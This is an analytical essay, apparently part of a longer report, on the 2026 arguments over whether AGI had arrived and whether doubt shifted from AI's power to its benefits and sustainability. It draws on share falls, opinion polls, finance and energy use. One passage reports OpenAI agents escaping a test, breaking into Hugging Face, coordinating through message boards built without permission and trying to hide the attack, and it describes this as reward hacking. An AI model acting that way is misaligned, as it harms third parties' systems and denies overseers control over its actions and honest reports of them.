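Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, published on 8 October, was harsher about the scores, reporting warnings from independent researchers and benchmark creators that Astra's records relied on "heavy prompt optimization". This describes ARC-AGI-3 poorly, because ARC Prize ran the tests itself and the harnesses differed in what the model could remember, though it may be true of some other benchmarks.

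Musser asked some of the people who had made the term popular. Agüera y Arcas still held that the first LLMs were general, though barely articulate, and by that standard AGI is several years old. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks today's machines still don't qualify, because a truly intelligent system would learn much better than people do while reading far less. Goertzel had been using Astra and said that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His first point is a weak objection to calling a system human-level, since such a system need not do anything a person can't.

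### February and September compared

| | January and February | September |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Two investors and four academics | The president of the company that built the model and the head of the company that supplied its chips |
| Evidence | Existing results or an example, tied to a stated definition | A new model with new test scores, but no stated definition |
| Reach | Mainly newsletters, blogs and specialist sites | Business and general news outlets in several countries within days |
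| Main objections | Good answers do not prove intelligence, and the definition is too weak | The speakers profit from the claim, the scores depend on the set-up, and nobody said what AGI means |

Times of Oman reported Jensen Huang's September post by Monday morning in *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026), and Revell (2026) covered it for Fox Business a day later in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. In India, Kanchwala reported it for the Free Press Journal in *'AGI Has Arrived'*. The speakers also had a much more obvious interest in the claim than Sequoia had. TechSpot objected to this in its headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

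In February, critics attacked a definition and ended up arguing about look-up tables and what a mind is. Critics in September had none to attack, so they turned to the speakers' motives and the test conditions, or brought their own definitions. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, a newsletter for teachers, took Brockman to be making a claim about history, that people would one day look back on this as the start of an era. Such a claim is very hard to refute when it is made.

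Gary Marcus commented in both rounds, and his position shifted. In February he and his co-authors had called the models statistical approximations. On the evening of Astra's launch, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra impressive and accepted that it builds symbolic models of the games it plays, which he had long said AI would need. ARC Prize had found Astra inventing a compact shorthand to track objects, rules and plans. Marcus doubted how robust the ability was and still denied that success on ARC-AGI proved AGI.

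### Vague words and clear cases

Chen and colleagues anticipated the objection that AGI is too vague a term to use. They wrote that "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries". People use the word "bald" in the same way. Something could clearly be AGI even if Siegler is right that no one will ever agree on a definition.

The answer works less well against Magnus, because he objects that human-level intelligence combines many different abilities, as well as having a vague boundary. Baldness varies roughly along one scale, but intelligence, if he is right, is more like health. A person with nothing wrong with them is healthy and a person whose organs are all failing is not, but those cases don't help us decide whether a marathon runner who is going blind is healthy. A pocket calculator is an easy case because it fails at nearly everything. A model that proves theorems but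 miscounts coffee mugs is a hard one, because the verdict depends on how much weight each ability gets. People's abilities are uneven too, but we are used to that and have long since decided to overlook it.

How much the term's unclear boundary matters depends on how the term is used. Clear cases of AGI may be enough for an essay in *Nature* that asks readers to rethink their place in the world, but Microsoft and OpenAI needed a way to decide whether the first borderline system counted. The two companies tried using a sum of money, then a panel of experts, and finally settled on fixed dates.

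## The argument that doubt was moving from AI's power to its benefits and sustainability

In an essay of 6 February 2026 that paired the Sequoia and *Nature* declarations, the newsletter *Contemplations on the Tree of Woe* argued that people were giving up their doubts about AI's power and would start to doubt its benefits and sustainability instead. Few of the people who argued about AGI that year had a contract that depended on the term, and most had more reason to care whether AI would benefit them.

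Tree of Woe is a pen name. The entry for *Contemplations on the Tree of Woe* in Reletter, a directory of newsletters, lists the name first among four writers but gives no legal name. On the newsletter's front page, Tree of Woe jokingly offers subscribers the "despair, doom, and pessimism" they may be lacking, so the author had no obvious reason to flatter the AI industry.

### The prediction and the evidence for it

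The author quoted the prediction in February, about five weeks after making it in an essay called "Predictions and Prophecies for 2026". The essay describes opinion about AI as a chart, with how effective people think AI is on the vertical axis and a range from optimists to "doomers" on the horizontal axis. It predicts that during 2026 people will move closer to agreement about how effective AI is, but spread out further between optimists and doomers.

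The author did not define sustainability. It can mean that AI companies can keep paying for their growth, or that energy supplies, water and the climate can bear that growth, and people may worry about one but not the other.

By February, Tree of Woe thought opinion was converging much faster than expected, and cited the two declarations as proof. Sequoia mattered because other investors follow it and companies it had backed made up more than 20% of the value of the NASDAQ. The author also considered *Nature* the gatekeeper of scientific legitimacy.

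This is evidence about six people, none of whom had surveyed anyone else. Showing that opinion is converging requires measuring it at least twice. Sequoia's record is also less relevant than it looks, since a venture capital firm can be wrong about most of the companies it backs and still do very well if a few succeed hugely. *Nature* printed the letter from Marcus and his two co-authors within weeks, and Vannacci's in April. Appearing in *Nature* doesn't make a claim scientific consensus, or the claims in those letters would be consensus too.

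The author also extended the Comment's answer to the parrot objection. Mainstream neuroscience treats the mind as something the brain computes, and the author argued that scientists who accept this must say either that people and LLMs both have general intelligence or that neither does. That doesn't follow, because a scientist can believe that thinking is computation and still believe that a given program, like a pocket calculator's, performs the wrong computations.

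These objections are weaker against Tree of Woe's advice to plan for AI even if readers disagreed. The essay's reason was that what powerful people believe changes the world whether or not it is true. For instance, investors who expect agents to replace software will stop funding software companies. But this argument still depends on powerful people agreeing, and six of them are too few to show that they do.

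Replies under the essay were mixed. One reader argued that AI's growth depended on energy, materials, population and ecology, and would stall when it reached their limits. Another did not believe the claim about AGI and promised to read the papers.

### The share falls of early 2026

The author cited the stock market as evidence that elite opinion was correct. On 29 January Google launched Project Genie, a tool that generates playable worlds from a prompt, and games companies' shares fell the next day. On 30 January Anthropic launched plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. On Tuesday 3 February, shares in software, data and professional services companies fell sharply. The author dated this fall to 4 February and described the plug-ins as legal and compliance tools, but Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reported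 that they also covered sales, marketing and data analysis.

The author's figures mostly match those in news reports. The table compares them with figures from Reuters' *Videogame stocks slide on Google's AI model* (2026), another Reuters report on the software shares, CNN (2026) and ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*.

| | Fall according to Tree of Woe | Fall according to news reports |
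|---|---|---|
| Take-Two | 10% | 10% in afternoon trading (Reuters) |
| Roblox | 12% | Over 12% in afternoon trading (Reuters) |
| Unity | 21% | 21% in afternoon trading (Reuters) |
| Thomson Reuters | 18% | Nearly 18% during the day (Reuters), 15.83% at the close (CNN) |
| LegalZoom | 20% | 19.68% (CNN) |
| Software shares as a group | 15%, the worst since 2008 | Nearly 5% for the S&P 500 software and services index (ITPro), 5.69% for a software fund on the Tuesday (CNN) |

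Only the 15% figure looks badly wrong for a single day, and it probably covers a longer period. The author's estimate that $300 billion had "evaporated" is about right for the Tuesday alone. ITPro put the loss over six days at $830 billion.

Tree of Woe argued that these falls were the opposite of a bursting AI bubble. If investors had decided that AI was fake, AI companies' shares would have crashed, whereas "all the other stocks are crashing". But AI stocks fell too. Reuters reported that Nvidia fell 2.8%, Microsoft 2.9% and Oracle 3.4% on the Tuesday, and ITPro wrote that AI stocks had already "taken a battering" that year. Investors did, however, single out companies whose products the plug-ins might replace. RELX, a British provider of legal analytics, fell 14%, and its Dutch rival Wolters Kluwer fell about 13%.

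Some investors sold for other reasons. Shares in the French advertising group Publicis fell more than 9% after it announced its results. Thomson Reuters shares had already lost about 22% in 2025, and RELX shares had been falling since the previous February, well before the plug-ins existed. Worries about AI may have contributed to those earlier losses too.

The author conceded that share prices cannot prove anything about reality, since they may only show how persuasive elite opinion is. The author imagined Exxon's shares falling because the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg had given a speech at the United Nations, and shares in the bookseller Borders falling because people really had started buying books from Amazon. The author thought the falls of early 2026 were more like the Borders case, with investors reacting to disruption that had already happened, because Anthropic had released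 working plug-ins and Genie had generated worlds on camera.

But nobody had yet shown that Anthropic had taken customers from anyone, as Amazon had from Borders. The plug-ins had been out for four days, including a weekend, and law firms do not cancel a legal database that quickly. Thomson Reuters was not due to report its latest results until that Thursday. Because the plug-ins existed, investors were reacting to more than a speech, but they were still guessing how many customers would leave.

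Reuters reported at the time that traders and analysts thought fear often outweighed the companies' fundamentals. "Sometimes the market just shoots first and asks questions later," a Toronto portfolio manager told the agency. Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each regained a little over 1% the next day, according to CNN, while the software fund fell another 1%. Sherwood News (2026) reported that experts did not expect Genie to kill the games industry. At the time, Genie was available in America only to people who paid $125 a month, and high memory prices were also hurting hardware makers.

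Investors' guess that AI would hurt software companies could be right even if AI is not generally intelligent. Many of these companies charge for each person who uses the product. An analyst at the fund manager Schroders told Reuters that AI threatens this model by letting businesses do more with fewer staff. A narrow tool could do that just as well. The share falls therefore support the claim that AI is commercially powerful, which was close to what Sequoia meant by AGI, but not the claim in *Nature*.

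### Writers who granted the power and doubted the rest

The mix of opinions that Tree of Woe predicted had already appeared at the start of January. In *Nine AI predictions for 2026*, from the newsletter Transformer, managing editor Jasper Jackson called a financial crash "highly likely" but added that AI itself was not a bubble. His colleague Shakeel Hashim called Claude Code with Opus 4.5 "a genuine marvel" and expected talk of an AI slowdown to be over by the end of the year. These predictions are compatible, because a technology can spread quickly while the companies that paid for it lose money, though one reader was amused that the newsletter seemed to predict both failure and success.

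A few days earlier, in *AI predictions for 2026*, Piper (2025) had also distinguished AI's power from its effects, expecting it to transform the digital world but leave readers' daily lives "basically the same".

In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing American magazine *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) took this as proof of the technology's destructive power. He wrote that some 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and tried to cover it up, using message boards they had built without permission. He did not think the agents had shown superhuman intelligence, but he wanted governments to regulate AI aggressively.

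Six academics read the same incident very differently. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) denied that the agents had "gone rogue" and held OpenAI fully responsible. OpenAI had trained its models to be highly persistent, removed many safeguards, set them tasks that involved breaking into software, and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. The agents then did the tasks in a way nobody had intended, a fault known as reward hacking, which also occurs in robot vacuum cleaners.

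They make a good case about blame, but it has little bearing on how powerful these systems are. A system that can find and exploit real weaknesses in another company's software is dangerous whether or not it intends anything. Unlike robot vacuum cleaners, these systems can also organise themselves in groups of 1,200.

Hattiangadi and colleagues also called the expectation of imminent AGI "baseless". Companies expect AI to speed up its own development, but the academics saw no evidence that this was likely to produce AGI, and asked why machines should be able to work out what their builders cannot. Machines can sometimes do this, since AI had by then found several proofs that human mathematicians had been unable to find. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites a METR assessment, published the day after the academics' article, which found that Anthropic's models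 had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because of AI. The academics' other point, that a bottleneck in hardware, data or basic science could still hold up progress, is harder to dismiss.

Williams, who writes about philosophy and psychology, defends what he calls responsible scepticism. He doubts that AI will soon automate its own development, become superintelligent and transform the world within a few years. But he grants that AI is improving fast and does not assume that any human ability is beyond machines. To counter more dismissive sceptics, he cites a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with excellent records gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025.

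Dwayne Monroe, a technologist and critic of the industry, conceded much less. In *The AGI Inquisition*, Monroe (2026) called AGI a marketing term and saw desperation in the announcements that greeted GPT-6 Astra. He thought that war with Iran, which had restricted supplies of fuel, helium and aluminium, would combine with local opposition to data centres to end the AI age. He gave no figures. Shortages could slow the building of data centres, but they would not stop people from using existing ones.

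Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, object to treating AI as one thing, since the word covers everything from surveillance cameras to chatbots. They argue that fear of AI can work as advertising, because a company that says its product might destroy civilisation is implying that the product is immensely powerful. On this view, doubters who dwell on catastrophe help to sell the technology. This is a useful warning about executives' motives, but a claim can be good for sales and still be true. OpenAI acknowledged some of the break-ins that Futrelle described only after journalists and outside researchers had uncovered them.

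The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman was more hopeful about his own field. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), he thought that AI could strengthen mathematics if institutions protected credit for discoveries, the confidentiality of unpublished ideas, and the training of young mathematicians. He proposed an academic consortium to offer powerful AI tools with enforceable guarantees.

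| Writer | Does the writer grant AI's power? | Does the writer expect AI to be beneficial and sustainable? |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson, in Transformer (January) | Yes | Expects a financial crash |
| Marcus (predictions for 2026) | No, expects no AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Calls the economics "dubious" |
| Monroe (September) | No | No, material limits will end the boom |
| Futrelle (September) | Yes | Expects harm without strict regulation |
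| Klainerman (October) | Yes, in mathematics | Yes, in mathematics, with safeguards |
| Hattiangadi and colleagues (November) | No, not as AGI or anything close to it | No, because of the climate |
| Luccioni and LaCroix (November) | Only for particular systems | Sees harm now, but thinks better rules could help |
| Williams (November) | Yes, but doubts imminent superintelligence | Expects change to be slower and more uneven than enthusiasts do |

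Eight writers are too few to count as a sample, but they are enough to show that the phrase "give way to" is inaccurate. Marcus, Monroe, and Hattiangadi and her colleagues still doubted AI's power when they began to doubt its benefits. Eryk Salvaggio also doubted both when he questioned whether LLMs were worth their costs. Landgrebe and Smith were still calling AGI impossible in October.

Lewis Liu refused to call agents AGI but expected them to add trillions of dollars to the world economy, while Marc Andreessen accepted both that AGI had arrived and that AI would bring enormous benefits. People can hold any combination of views on whether AGI has arrived and how much AI will benefit the world, so agreement on one question need not produce division on the other.

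The prediction fits Jackson, Futrelle and Williams better. All three take AI's power seriously and have doubts about other things, although Tree of Woe did not mention Williams's main doubt, which is about speed. An essay in the magazine The Argument gives a different history of these complaints, in which academics objected to "stochastic parrots", then artists to plagiarism, and now internet users complain that machine-written "slop" is crowding out human writing. People therefore objected to AI's effects well before anyone at Sequoia declared AGI.

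### What the polls found

If Tree of Woe was right about the public as well as elites, polls should show growing agreement that AI is capable and a growing split over whether it is good. Pollsters have asked about AI's benefits far more often than about its abilities.

Americans still disagreed about AI's ability by the summer. In a July YouGov poll of 1,110 adult citizens, 33% said AI could think better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. Respondents rated AI above people at factual questions, by 44% to 18%, but below people at creative ones, by 37% to 25%. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* reports an earlier poll in which 43% said that AI could not reason better than humans.

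The July result may support Chen and colleagues' view, since 58% of respondents thought AI was at least as good a thinker as the average person. But some respondents may have been judging the people rather than AI. Just over half said that AI thinks better than Donald Trump, and almost exactly the same share said so about Joe Biden. YouGov also recruits from an opt-in panel, which anyone can join, and such panels can give badly biased results. In one opt-in poll cited in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

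Pew came closest to asking about usefulness and benefit together. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February, about two weeks after the Comment appeared. Thirty per cent of all respondents said that using chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said it hurt. Since only 49% used chatbots, about three in five users felt more productive. Yet 40% of all adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected a positive one. Fewer expected a negative effect on their own lives (31%), and more expected a positive one (23%).

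The combination fits Tree of Woe's prediction, though the totals do not show how many people gave both answers. The strongest hint comes from adults under 30. Gottfried and colleagues found that they stood out for using AI but were also the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting it to harm society. Knowing what the tools can do had evidently not won them over. However, people may find a chatbot helpful without having any opinion about its intelligence, let alone about whether it is AGI.

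The evidence on AI's benefits is much clearer. Roser compared five surveys that recruited people at random and found more negative than positive answers in every one. The table gives results from that comparison and from the February Pew survey. It also includes Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, and the October poll reported in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026).

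| Survey in 2026 | Question | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | Effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% |
| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | 39% | 9% |
| Pew, June | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, September | More harm or more good in daily life | 53% | 34% |
| ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos, October | Bad or good for society | 57% | 42% |

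Much of the variation comes from the wording of the surveys. When a survey offers a middle answer, many people choose it, and the share of optimists drops to about one in ten. Many people were worried, many were in between and few were enthusiastic, so the public had not split into the predicted rival camps of optimists and doomers. The worry also crossed party lines. Roser reports that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

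The doubt was not new either. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, which returned opinion to about where it was soon after ChatGPT came out. Pew's figures do show a lasting change. In 2021 about twice as many people were concerned as excited, and by June 2026 it was more than five times as many, though Pew had described AI a little differently in the earlier survey.

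The events of the summer seem to have had little effect on the overall balance of opinion. Quinnipiac University Poll called its September result "little changed" from March, although in between agents had escaped from tests and OpenAI's president had welcomed everyone to the AGI era. In September, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI might threaten human survival, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that AI is weak. But 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves.

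Specialists are more hopeful about AI than the public, but not by enough to suggest that understanding AI removes doubts about its impact. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reported that 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public viewed AI's long-term impact favourably. An earlier Pew survey found favourable views among 56% of experts and 17% of the public.

Nearly all of these figures are American. In most of the more than 30 countries that Stanford HAI (2026) covers, majorities say that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. South-East Asians are the most optimistic, while North Americans and Europeans expect less benefit. Readers in different regions could therefore have very different impressions of where opinion was heading.

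### Output, debt and energy

The fact that people doubted AI's benefits does not show that they had good reason to. On productivity, Hashim quoted in Transformer the writer Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models were becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it later.

Patel's comment is a good example of doubting AI's benefits while taking its ability for granted. But it is an impression rather than a measurement, and it predates the stronger models of 2026. Hashim himself expected software companies to release products much faster during the year and bankers' productivity to rise a little. Many of the chatbot users in Pew's survey also reported feeling more productive, though this doesn't show that they produced more.

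Financial sustainability depends on whether enough revenue arrives in time. In January Transformer reported that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of $830 billion, about 40 times its annual revenue. The consultancy Bain estimated that AI companies would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to cover their expected computing costs, and would fall $800 billion short. Technology companies had also moved more than $120 billion of data-centre spending off their balance sheets. Jackson thought this could spread losses to pension funds and other investors if the boom ended badly.

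Much of the public shared the suspicion. In mid-February, a week after Tree of Woe's essay, YouGov (2026) found that a majority of Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI.

Investors were also nervous. Jackson reported in Transformer that credit default swaps against Oracle, which are bets that the company will fail to repay its debts, were higher than at any time since 2009. He also pointed to circular financing deals, which had left companies such as Oracle and Nvidia increasingly dependent on very few customers. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and its customer. Jackson thought the situation differed from 2008 because the assets behind the debt are real and the risk is visible.

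A crash would not show that AI was useless, because AI could benefit its users while being financially unsustainable for its makers. Marcus complained that few AI companies apart from Nvidia were making a profit and that none had much of a technical advantage over its rivals. That is bad for investors, but competition between similar products tends to keep prices low, which is good for users.

The environmental doubt is about physical resources. Hattiangadi and colleagues, linking to a United Nations University publication, write that AI's energy demand is expected to reach 3% of global consumption by 2030, and that fossil fuels will probably meet most of the increase. They do not say whether they mean electricity or all energy. Forecasts of this size usually refer to electricity, which is only about a fifth of the energy people use. Hattiangadi and colleagues also cite a United Nations report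 that warming could reach 2.8 degrees Celsius this century, and say that the world must cut emissions by 18% before 2030 to have even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Even on the larger reading, AI would account for a small part of the world's energy use, so it would make a hard target only somewhat harder to reach. The burden is much heavier where data centres cluster. Luccioni and LaCroix report that the building boom has strained local power grids and water supplies, and that places including New York State, San Francisco and Thailand have temporarily halted construction. In the October poll quoted by Political Wire, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres, and even more opposed them in their own community.

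Many Americans may worry more about household bills than the climate. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern as AI improves, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses.

Supporters of AI often reply that it will make up for its environmental harm by helping to solve the climate crisis. Hattiangadi and colleagues answer that there is little reason to expect AGI before it is too late. Their environmental argument therefore relies on their doubts about AI's power, the kind of doubt that Tree of Woe expected to fade. If they have underestimated the technology, they would have to weigh its extra emissions against any reductions it might bring, and by November nobody had reliable figures for those reductions.
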